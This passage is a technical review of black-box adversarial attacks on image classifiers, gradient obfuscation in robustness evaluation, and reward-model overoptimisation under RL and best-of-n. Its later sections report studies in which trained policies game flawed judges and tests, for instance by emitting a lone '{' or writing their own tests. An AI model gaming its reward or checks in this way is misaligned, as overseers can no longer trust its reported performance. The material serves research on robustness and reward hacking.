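*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) drops gradient estimation. The attack first covers the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, sets the change throughout the square to either +ε or −ε. It keeps the square only if this narrows the gap between the true label's score and that of the highest-scoring other label.

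On a 224×224 photograph, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide, and a fixed schedule shrinks them to 3 pixels over 10,000 queries. Every query tests an image that might already fool the classifier, whereas NES uses most of its queries to estimate gradients.

Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the design one part at a time on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. All versions eventually fooled the classifier on every photograph, but they differed greatly in speed:

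| Shape of each change | Signs within it | Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered pixels | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered pixels | one per colour | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| rectangle | one per colour | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per colour | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per colour | stripes | 73 | 11 |

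Their explanation for the squares is that these classifiers are convolutional. The first layer slides small square filters across the image, and among shapes of equal area, a square fully covers the most filter positions. The argument concerns only the largest possible change in the first layer, so it is more a motivation than a proof, but the measurements are consistent with it.

The stripes are also tuned to convolutional networks. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the median attack needed a single query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the photographs. Square Attack even outperforms PGD on some defended classifiers, because their gradients are misleading.

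Suya and colleagues find a similar pattern across the literature. Attacks that estimate gradients tend to do better when the goal is the smallest possible change to the image, while random search tends to do better when the attacker may make any change within a fixed limit, especially a limit that applies to each pixel value separately.

### Attacks that see only the label

HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), combines many labels into an estimate of the gradient, whereas the Boundary Attack uses each label only to accept or reject a random move. HopSkipJump starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and searches along the line to the original photograph for the point where the label changes. It then submits many slightly noisy copies of the image at that point, uses the copies that keep the wrong label to estimate which way to move, takes a step that way,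 and searches for the boundary again.

For a linear scorer, an attacker at this point loses surprisingly little by seeing labels instead of scores. Exactly on the boundary, the label of a noisy copy gives the sign of aᵢ but not its size. Averaging sign(aᵢ)·uᵢ instead of aᵢuᵢ multiplies the cosine by √(2/π), or about 0.8, as long as n is much smaller than d. About 157 labels therefore give as good a direction as 100 scores.

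Most of the extra queries go to finding the boundary and returning to it. A binary search needs ten queries to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the starting distance, and the attack has to repeat the search after every step. The attack also begins with an image that looks nothing like the original. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump has a higher success rate and a smaller median change than the Boundary Attack. *ADBA* (2024) describes an attack that skips the exact search. It tries two directions at the same distance, and if only one changes the label, it keeps that one.

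### The best current figures

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, September 2026) introduces RIBA, the newest of these attacks, which again uses a policy. RIBA trains a new policy for every photograph. The policy consists only of a mean and a spread for each of 3,072 numbers, which RIBA enlarges into a change to the full image. The classifier scores each change the policy produces, and RIBA stores the result. A very small network, the critic, learns from these results to predict the scores.

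RIBA then improves the policy by following the critic's gradient, making 120 policy updates for each query to the classifier. The critic is a learned model of the scores, so its gradient lets RIBA use the pathwise estimator without access to the classifier's internals. The reward is the log-probability of the most probable wrong label minus that of the true label. Without the logarithm, the mean number of queries in a test on small photographs rose from 107 to 579, because small changes in a confident classifier's output gave too weak a signal.

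All the results below use ε = 0.05, and the query counts cover successful attacks only:

| Attack | Goal | Classifier | Success | Mean queries | Median queries | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | chosen label | Inception v3 | 99.2% | – | 11,550 | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Bandits | any wrong label | Inception v3 | 96.6% | 957 | 218 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Square Attack | any wrong label | Inception v3 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
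| Bandits | any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 98.6% | 727 | 136 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Square Attack | any wrong label | ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 73 | 11 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Square Attack | any wrong label | Inception v3 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | Krone and colleagues |
| RIBA | any wrong label | Inception v3 | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | Krone and colleagues |
| Square Attack | any wrong label | ViT-B/16 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 | Krone and colleagues |
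| RIBA | any wrong label | ViT-B/16 | 100% | 311 | 79 | Krone and colleagues |

The NES row is not comparable with the others because that attack aimed for a chosen label. Untargeted attacks now need few queries to make up for the missing gradient. Square Attack's median of 11 queries on ResNet-50 is no more than the number of forward passes in a short PGD run, although PGD could often stop after a few steps on an undefended classifier.

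RIBA's advantage over Square Attack depends on the classifier and the measure. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, RIBA has a lower median query count but a higher mean, because it needs fewer queries on a typical photograph and more on some difficult ones. On Inception v3, its median and mean are both higher, though on the hardest 5% of photographs it averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,779. Krone and colleagues suggest that the stripes work less well on vision transformers because they were designed before those models existed. On a classifier of small photographs that had been trained to resist attack, RIBA and PGD each succeeded on 18% of a sample of 100, with PGD allowed 10,000 steps.

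*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compares the main score-based attacks on the same 1,000 photographs, limiting the L2 norm of the change to 16.37. On Inception v3, NES averaged 1,726 queries, Bandits 836, Square Attack 352 and the paper's own attack, LeBA, 244. LeBA relies on more than queries, since it starts with gradients from a substitute classifier and retrains the substitute on the target's answers during the attack. On VGG-16, LeBA had no advantage over Square Attack, averaging 146 queries to Square Attack's 142.

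### What the counts leave out

Leaving failures out of the average query count makes weak attacks look better than they are. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can't know in advance which photographs will defeat the attack, and so makes queries on the failures as well. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the average for NES in their Inception v3 test from 1,726 to about 2,700, but the average for Square Attack only from 352 to about 410.

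Suya and colleagues object mainly to the assumptions behind published comparisons, which can give a new attack information that its rivals lack. For example, ODS-RGF was compared with Square Attack, but only ODS-RGF had substitute models. Evaluations also tend to report a single success rate and query count, although some images and tasks are much harder than others.

Evaluations usually leave out the attacker's own computing time as well. Suya and colleagues showed that when transfer attacks are given equal time instead of equal numbers of steps, some can take more steps and succeed more often. A table of queries likewise leaves out RIBA's 120 policy updates per query and its 40 updates to the critic. This is reasonable if the classifier's owner charges for each query, but misleading if the attacker is short of time.

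The standard cap of 10,000 queries doesn't fit every attacker. Someone trying to get malware past a victim's filter may have no way to query it. Another attacker may have the classifier on their own machine, in encrypted hardware that hides its weights, and be able to query it as often as they like.

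## Classifiers whose gradients mislead the attacker

An attacker with the weights can usually compute some gradient, but it describes only very small changes to the input. PGD relies on that direction still helping over a full step. On some classifiers it doesn't, and an attacker who can read every weight then does worse than one who can only send queries. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls the gradient obfuscated when a defence's design causes this failure.

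### A staircase with one pixel

Suppose a picture has a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1, and the classifier gives the wrong label a score of x. The attacker starts at 0.32, may move by up to 0.3, and needs a score of 0.6. The slope is 1 everywhere, so PGD climbs to 0.6 and succeeds. The defender then rounds the brightness down to one decimal place before scoring it:

s(x) = ⌊10x⌋ / 10

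The graph of score against brightness is now a staircase. At a brightness of 0.32 the score is 0.3, and small changes in brightness don't change it, so the slope is zero and PGD doesn't move. But a brightness of 0.6 still scores 0.6 and is still within the attacker's allowed range.

A slight tilt makes the gradient wrong instead of zero:

s(x) = ⌊10x⌋ / 10 − 0.5 · (x − ⌊10x⌋ / 10)

Every tread now slopes downwards at −0.5, so PGD moves left, away from the high scores. Two queries at 0.22 and 0.42 return 0.19 and 0.39, which gives a slope of (0.39 − 0.19) / 0.2 = 1, the overall slope of the staircase. Queries at 0.31 and 0.33 return 0.295 and 0.285, which gives −0.5 again. A query attack therefore works here only if its queries are far enough apart to land on different treads.

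Athalye and colleagues call missing or incorrect gradients shattered, and they describe two other kinds of obfuscation. Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices on every run. If the slope is 3 on half of the runs and −1 on the other half, a single run gives the wrong sign half the time, although the average slope is 1. Averaging ten runs reduces the chance of a wrong sign to about 5%. Vanishing gradients come from long chains of computation, because the slopes of the stages multiply. Fifty stages with a slope of 0.5 give a total slope of about 10⁻¹⁵, and rounding errors can easily be larger than that. The same multiplication can also make gradients explode.

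### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all claimed to have white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially, with a 45% success rate.

To attack a defence whose output changes in steps, the attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Many defences clean up the image before classifying it and return nearly the same picture, so the attacker can treat the cleaning step as having a slope of 1 on the backward pass. Using the approximation on both passes worked far worse or not at all. For defences that make random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of those choices.

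| Defence | Obfuscation | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image quilting and similar transformations | shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Accuracy here means the share of photographs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Thermometer encoding is a step function of brightness. With ten levels, it turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs generated during training to fool it, gave about 50% accuracy without the encoding, so adding the encoding made the network easier to fool. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network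 had never been trained against a strong one.

### Probing with finite steps

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, avoided the gradient altogether. They used SPSA, an older optimisation method that works much like NES. Each probe v is a random pattern of +1s and −1s instead of Gaussian noise, and each pair of scores gives one estimate of the gradient:

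g = v · [ f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) ] / 2δ

The probe width δ is the important quantity because scores at two points a finite distance apart can reveal a trend that the gradient does not show.

One target compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, which blocks the gradient. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 15% against images made to fool the undefended network and 0% against SPSA. The other, PixelDefend, adjusts an image until a generative model assigns it a higher probability. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, fell from 75% under a transfer attack to 10% under SPSA. This test covered only 100 images because the attack was slow, but the result is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached by approximating the gradient.

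Uesato and colleagues broke two more defences without SPSA. One was a denoising network whose designers had tested it only on transferred adversarial images. Its accuracy was 75% on those images but 0% against ordinary PGD run through the denoiser and classifier together.

### When the loss or the step size is at fault

PGD can also fail on a classifier with no staircase in it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many failures to PGD's fixed step size and to cross-entropy, its usual loss. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy is:

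∇L = (1 − p) · ∇(z₂ − z₁)

Here p is the probability of the true label, and z₁ and z₂ are the logits, the raw scores for the true and the wrong label. If z₁ exceeds z₂ by 200, then 1 − p is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. Dividing both logits by 100 makes 1 − p about 0.12 and restores the gradient without changing any predicted label.

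Croce and Hein's remedy has two parts. The first, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps, then halves them and restarts from the best point so far when progress stalls. The second, an alternative loss called DLR, divides the gap between the leading logits by another gap between logits, so that their scale cancels out. Their combined attack, AutoAttack, runs APGD once with the original loss and once with DLR. It also runs FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. A photograph counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

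AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic classifiers. Four of those trained on CIFAR-10 show how much a verdict can depend on the attack:

| Classifier | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| B | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
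| C | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| D | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

Classifier B seems almost immune until the attacker changes the loss, which requires no extra access. Query attacks work better than every gradient attack on classifier C, but on D they miss most of the fooling images that gradient attacks find.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train the classifier under attack instead of the attacker. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, treat an image classifier as a policy that takes a photograph as input and samples a label. The reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the labels sampled in training are drawn uniformly at random to encourage exploration. The attacks on the trained classifier are standard and don't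 use reinforcement learning.

These are the accuracies of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | No attack | PGD | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 90.74% | 5.00% | 15.42% | 11.6% |
| RL | 88.50% | 55.77% | 16.71% | 11.96% |
| Supervised, adversarial | 90.11% | 4.96% | 24.87% | 19.55% |
| RL, adversarial | 87.63% | 48.63% | 36.27% | 32.41% |

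Plain RL training gives a 51-point lead under PGD but almost none under the other attacks. Zou and colleagues conclude that RL training makes fooling images harder to find using gradients but doesn't remove them. Transfer attacks support this conclusion, since images made to fool the supervised network cut the RL-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%.

The last two columns both come from an AutoAttack run, in which accuracy never rises from one component to the next and is identical for the second and third. This suggests that the figures are cumulative, so 11.96% would be the accuracy left after all four attacks, not after Square Attack alone. The paper states that PGD's limit of 7.0 applied to the length of the whole change, but doesn't say how AutoAttack measured its own limit of 7.0. The supervised adversarial network had 87.03% clean accuracy in the AutoAttack test and 90.11% in the PGD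 test, so the two tests may have used different training runs.

A cleaner comparison comes from two PGD tests in the same paper. One limited the length of the change to 3.5, and the other limited each colour value to a change of 16/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the longest change that the second rule allows is:

(16/255) · √3072 ≈ 3.48

Every image allowed by the second rule is therefore also allowed by the first. Yet the RL-trained network kept 65.52% accuracy under the first attack and 4.18% under the second. Assuming both tests used the same network and photographs, the first attack failed to find fooling images that its own limit allowed for at least 61% of the photographs. The second attack also used gradients and took 100 steps, compared with 250 for the first.

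### Does the proposed mechanism hold?

Zou and colleagues attribute the PGD result to noise in RL training, which they argue flattens the loss and leaves gradients that are small and unstable in direction. During an attack, successive gradients had a cosine of about 0.8 on the supervised network and about −0.2 on the RL-trained network. The RL-trained network's gradients were also shorter, with a length of about 0.1 compared with 0.6 for the supervised network.

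The negative cosine supports part of the explanation because it shows that PGD partly reverses direction from one step to the next. A fixed step of 0.3 that kept overshooting could also cause this, and a run with smaller steps would test that possibility. The gradient's length matters less because this version of PGD divides the gradient by its length before each step. Zou and colleagues prove that smaller gradients lower an upper bound on how fast the loss can rise, but rescaling the logits can shrink the gradients without changing any label.

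They explain the weak effect under the per-value limit by arguing that taking signs discards the information that RL training disrupts. But a sign still gives a direction for each colour value, so the sign attack would also have failed if the gradients had contained no usable direction.

The link to RL is weaker still. As the paper writes the training objective, a wrong label earns nothing and so changes nothing, while a correct one produces the ordinary supervised update. With ten classes and half of the labels drawn at random, the expected update for a photograph x with true label y is:

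(0.05 + 0.5 · π(y|x)) · ∇θ log π(y|x)

The second factor is the supervised update, so for each photograph, RL training pushes in the same direction as supervised training on average, but with less weight on photographs that the network gets wrong. The sampling noise or this weighting could still matter, but the training runs also differed in other ways. The RL-trained networks ran for 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and the supervised ones for 100, and only the supervised runs lowered the learning rate at the end. Without a supervised run of equal length, the experiment can't separate these causes.

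Results on ResNet-18, a larger network, also suggest that PGD is the problem. With pretraining, the supervised version kept 67.61% accuracy under the same attack and the RL version kept 65.07%. An undefended network shouldn't withstand changes of length 7.0 so often, because they are very large for such small images and shift a typical colour value by about 32 of its 256 levels. Uesato and colleagues used only queries to reduce another undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy with much smaller changes.

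The adversarially trained RL network is more convincingly robust, because it still beats its supervised counterpart under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Its lead shrinks to about one point on the harder CIFAR-100 (15.14% against 13.95%) and ImageNet-100 (8.94% against 8.08%). PGD overstates this network's robustness too. The network kept 48.63% accuracy when attacked directly but only 22.56% on images made to fool the adversarially trained supervised network.

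### When a failed attack counts as evidence

When an attack fails, a fooling input may still exist that the search didn't find. Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the worst possible loss and the loss the attack reaches. The worst possible loss usually can't be computed, but a second attack can show that the gap is large by reaching a much higher loss. A failed gradient attack is therefore evidence about the attack rather than about the model until a different optimiser has also failed. The same caution applies to reward models for text, including a process reward model that resisted a gradient search over tokens.

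Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has gone wrong:

- one-step attacks beat iterative ones
- black-box attacks beat white-box ones
- unlimited changes to the image don't bring 100% success
- random sampling finds fooling inputs that gradients miss
- a larger limit doesn't raise the success rate

Zou and colleagues' plain RL-trained network clearly shows the second sign and comes close to the fifth, since raising the limit on length from 0.5 to 3.5 lowered its accuracy under PGD only from 71.17% to 65.52%. A defence that shows none of the five signs may still obfuscate its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case of obfuscation.

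The second optimiser should also be able to succeed where the first failed. Another gradient attack may be enough if it changes the loss or the step size, as on classifier B, while a query attack needs wide enough probes and enough queries. Uesato and colleagues ran such a check on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. AutoAttack later lowered the published figure for a network trained in the same way from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the original PGD estimate was slightly too high.

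## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against one reward model

Developers usually optimise text against a reward model with either best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n replies, or reinforcement learning. Neither method computes the reward model's gradients, so obfuscating those gradients doesn't hinder them. With both methods, an error in the reward model comes up only if the policy generates a reply that triggers it.

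### From scores to updates

RL training converts each sampled reply's score into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the reply scored than expected. Training then makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict it. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory the second network would need, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. But GRPO often uses far more replies per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

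Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, rare successes count for more. For a group of eight replies that a scorer either accepts or rejects, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the advantage of an accepted reply as:

A = √( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

Here q is the share of the group that the scorer accepted. If it accepted one reply out of eight, that reply's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepted six, each of those has an advantage of about 0.54. So a reply that fools the scorer on a prompt where honest attempts fail gets more than four times the weight of an accepted reply on a prompt where most attempts succeed.

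Both algorithms limit how far one batch can move the policy. Write ρ for a token's probability under the current weights, divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The GRPO objective, which *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) writes out in full, contains this term for every token:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

With ε = 0.2, making a token in a good reply more likely no longer increases the objective once the token is 20% more likely than it was at sampling. A token that starts with a probability of 0.001 needs about 34 increases of 20% to reach 0.5, so even a reply with a very high reward takes many steps to become common.

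### What a KL penalty aims for

With a KL penalty, training tries to maximise:

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for a reply y written by the policy π, and π₀ is the reference policy. The policy that maximises J is:

π*(y) = (1/Z) · π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the score gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β · ln Z, and substituting this into J gives:

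J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the optimum as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence.

Suppose the reference policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 replies, and the exploit scores 1 while every other reply scores 0. The optimal policy multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(1/β). With β = 0.2, the factor is 148 and the exploit makes up 1.5% of replies. Halving β to 0.1 raises the factor to about 22,000 and the exploit's share to 69%.

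At the optimum, the exploit makes up more than half of the replies once it outscores other replies by more than about β · ln(1/p), where p is its probability under the reference policy. For β = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁴, this threshold is 0.92. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer raises the threshold only to 1.38, so rarity gives little protection against an exploit that scores well.

But the formula describes only where training would end if it ran to completion. It gives weight to every reply with a non-zero probability, including replies that the policy would never generate during a real run.

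### How often an exploit turns up

An exploit of probability p appears on average once every 1/p samples. If p is 10⁻⁴ and training draws 512 samples per step, the exploit appears about once every 20 steps.

A policy usually has to produce an exploit many times before training reinforces it enough to become a habit. Lyu and colleagues used GRPO, without a KL penalty, to train a small language model on maths problems. Another language model scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Some judges of this kind accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues listed 14 such patterns. Their policy produced one only 19 times in 174,760 answers, or about once in 9,200, and none of the three control runs that started without extra help learned to exploit the judge within 300 steps.

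To make exploitation happen, they fine-tuned the policy to write the patterns more often, at rates they chose. They then computed each pattern's exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples per step:

exposure = N · p · (share of examples the judge accepts)

N, the number of samples per step, was 256 in these runs. Exploitation began in 12 of the 33 runs with seeded patterns. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one the judge accepted most often. The step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and by then between 234 and 804 replies containing the pattern had been rewarded.

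This makes the discovery limit much tighter than 1/p suggests. At 512 samples a step and p = 10⁻⁴, collecting 234 rewarded replies would take more than 4,500 steps at the starting rate, even if the judge accepted every reply with the pattern. In practice it would take fewer steps, because each reward makes the pattern more common. In the main runs, the winning patterns received rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate.

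Lyu and colleagues recorded some predictions before training. In six further runs with only two seeded patterns each, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would become common first every time. These results come from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy and patterns that the experimenters had planted, so a larger model might find exploits that nobody had listed. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones.

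Exposure predicts the timing this well partly because the training recipe was nearly identical in every run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 coding runs with varied recipes. Most used a loophole that let the policy pass by writing its own tests, so the flaw was in the test program, not in a learned scorer. Some policies that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach the point where half of their attempts were cheating. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all shifted that point. More attempts could make it come earlier, as expected if the number of samples limits how soon the policy finds the exploit. Putting easy problems first also tended to make it come earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that honest solutions to the hard problems left for later are too rare to compete with the exploit, which is consistent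 with the GRPO advantages.

When an exploit appears alongside good work, the rewards for that work can also reinforce the exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges with planted biases. Policies began to exploit some biases by step 68 and others only by step 478. The biases exploited later were those that had seldom coincided with genuine success early in training.

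### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone, under two assumptions: no two replies have the same score, and no single reply is likely. Write u for the share of the reference policy's replies that score lower than a given reply. For a random reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is:

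KL = ∫ n · uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n · uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The integral runs from 0 to 1 and gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence. For example, if a prompt has two equally likely answers, picking the best of 1,000 samples almost always returns the same one. The true KL divergence is then at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9.

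Best-of-n can't make any reply more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. An exploit with a probability of 10⁻⁴ under that policy therefore appears in at most 10% of the replies chosen with n = 1,000, however high it scores. RL has no such limit, because each step samples from a policy that earlier steps have changed.

Always choosing the top-scoring reply also makes best-of-n sensitive to errors in the highest scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studied a softer version that picks one of the n replies at random, favouring those with higher scores. It found that this reduced overoptimisation, especially when the reward model was poor.

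### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring overoptimisation takes many trusted judgements, which would be expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, and the RL algorithm was PPO with no KL penalty.

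Gold reward first rose and then fell under both methods. With d = √KL, and with the starting policy's average reward set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Value of d at the peak | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / 4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The last two rows come from setting the slope of each curve to zero.

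Gao and colleagues connect α and β to two kinds of error. The reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to d, so the gap between that slope and α reflects selection for noise, which makes gains smaller than they look. The β term eventually makes gold reward fall, and they attribute it mainly to replies unlike the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had smaller β, while a single value of α fitted every size in RL.

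Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran n up to 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well. The RL curve is less certain because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

The averages hide a lot of variation between prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter reward model chose these answers:

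| n | Answer chosen, in brief | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher. Gold reward is more trustworthy than the small model's score, but it also has errors, and the experiment can't detect replies that both models wrongly score highly.

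Policy size made little difference to overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better replies than a smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same. The amount of preference data mattered more. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple formula for how much.

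Developers can also collect fresh preferences partway through training and fit a new reward model. Splitting a run of total distance d into k equal parts raises the final gold reward by β · d · ln k, if the coefficients stay the same for each reward model and the distances of the parts add up. Gao and colleagues derived this from their RL curve but did not test it.

Gold reward also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models directly on preference data to write summaries, and used GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward. The models allowed to drift furthest from their starting point did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the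 shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The evidence that gold reward peaks is therefore stronger than the evidence that each method has its own curve.

### RL against best-of-n, with and without a penalty

RL needed more KL than best-of-n because KL grows differently in the two methods. Doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats in best-of-n, while the KL of an RL run without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the reward model's score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. RL at first gained less gold reward than best-of-n for the same rise in score, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher.

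Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward reached at a given KL. A larger penalty only made runs stop earlier along the same curve of gold reward against KL. Penalised runs did score higher on the reward model at a given KL, so the gap between that score and the gold reward was wider.

The formula for π* helps to explain this. Among all policies with the same KL divergence, π* has the highest average score from the reward model. A KL penalty pushes training towards policies that score higher for a given KL divergence, whether the extra score comes from better replies or from the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also discourages large changes from the most recent policy, and they couldn't explain why this led to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty.

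KL can be a poor measure of effort. Suppose the reference policy chooses at random among 100 equally likely opening phrases, and training leads the policy to use the same one every time. Even if the phrase affects neither score, the policy has moved 4.6 nats from the reference, as far as best-of-n moves with n of about 270. RL can accumulate this kind of drift over thousands of noisy updates, while best-of-n changes the distribution only by selecting on the score.

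A policy can also change a lot while its average KL stays small. If it replies normally to 99% of prompts and always gives the other 1% a reply that originally had a probability of 10⁻⁴, its average KL is only 0.09 nats. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its score a great deal with very little KL. KL did produce clean trends for a single method and a fixed set-up, so it is still useful for deciding when to stop one kind of run.

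### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for the quantity that Gao and colleagues had not pinned down, the number of preference comparisons M. With K nats of KL to spend, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as:

√( min{ log M, K } )

Their theory starts from a large set of possible replies whose gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share a of the replies relevant. The gain over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards is then at most:

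σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2aM) } )

If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the original policy, a new policy whose KL divergence from it is limited to K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). Picking the best of 1,000 replies with a perfect scorer gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats and gains about 3.2σ. The limit at 5.9 nats is 3.4σ, so no method could gain much more than best-of-n at the same KL divergence.

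The term with M comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and give no information about the rest, so a policy can't do better than to pick the best relevant reply among those 2M. The best of m normal draws is on average no more than √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, which gives the logarithm. This holds for any method of turning the comparisons into a reward model.

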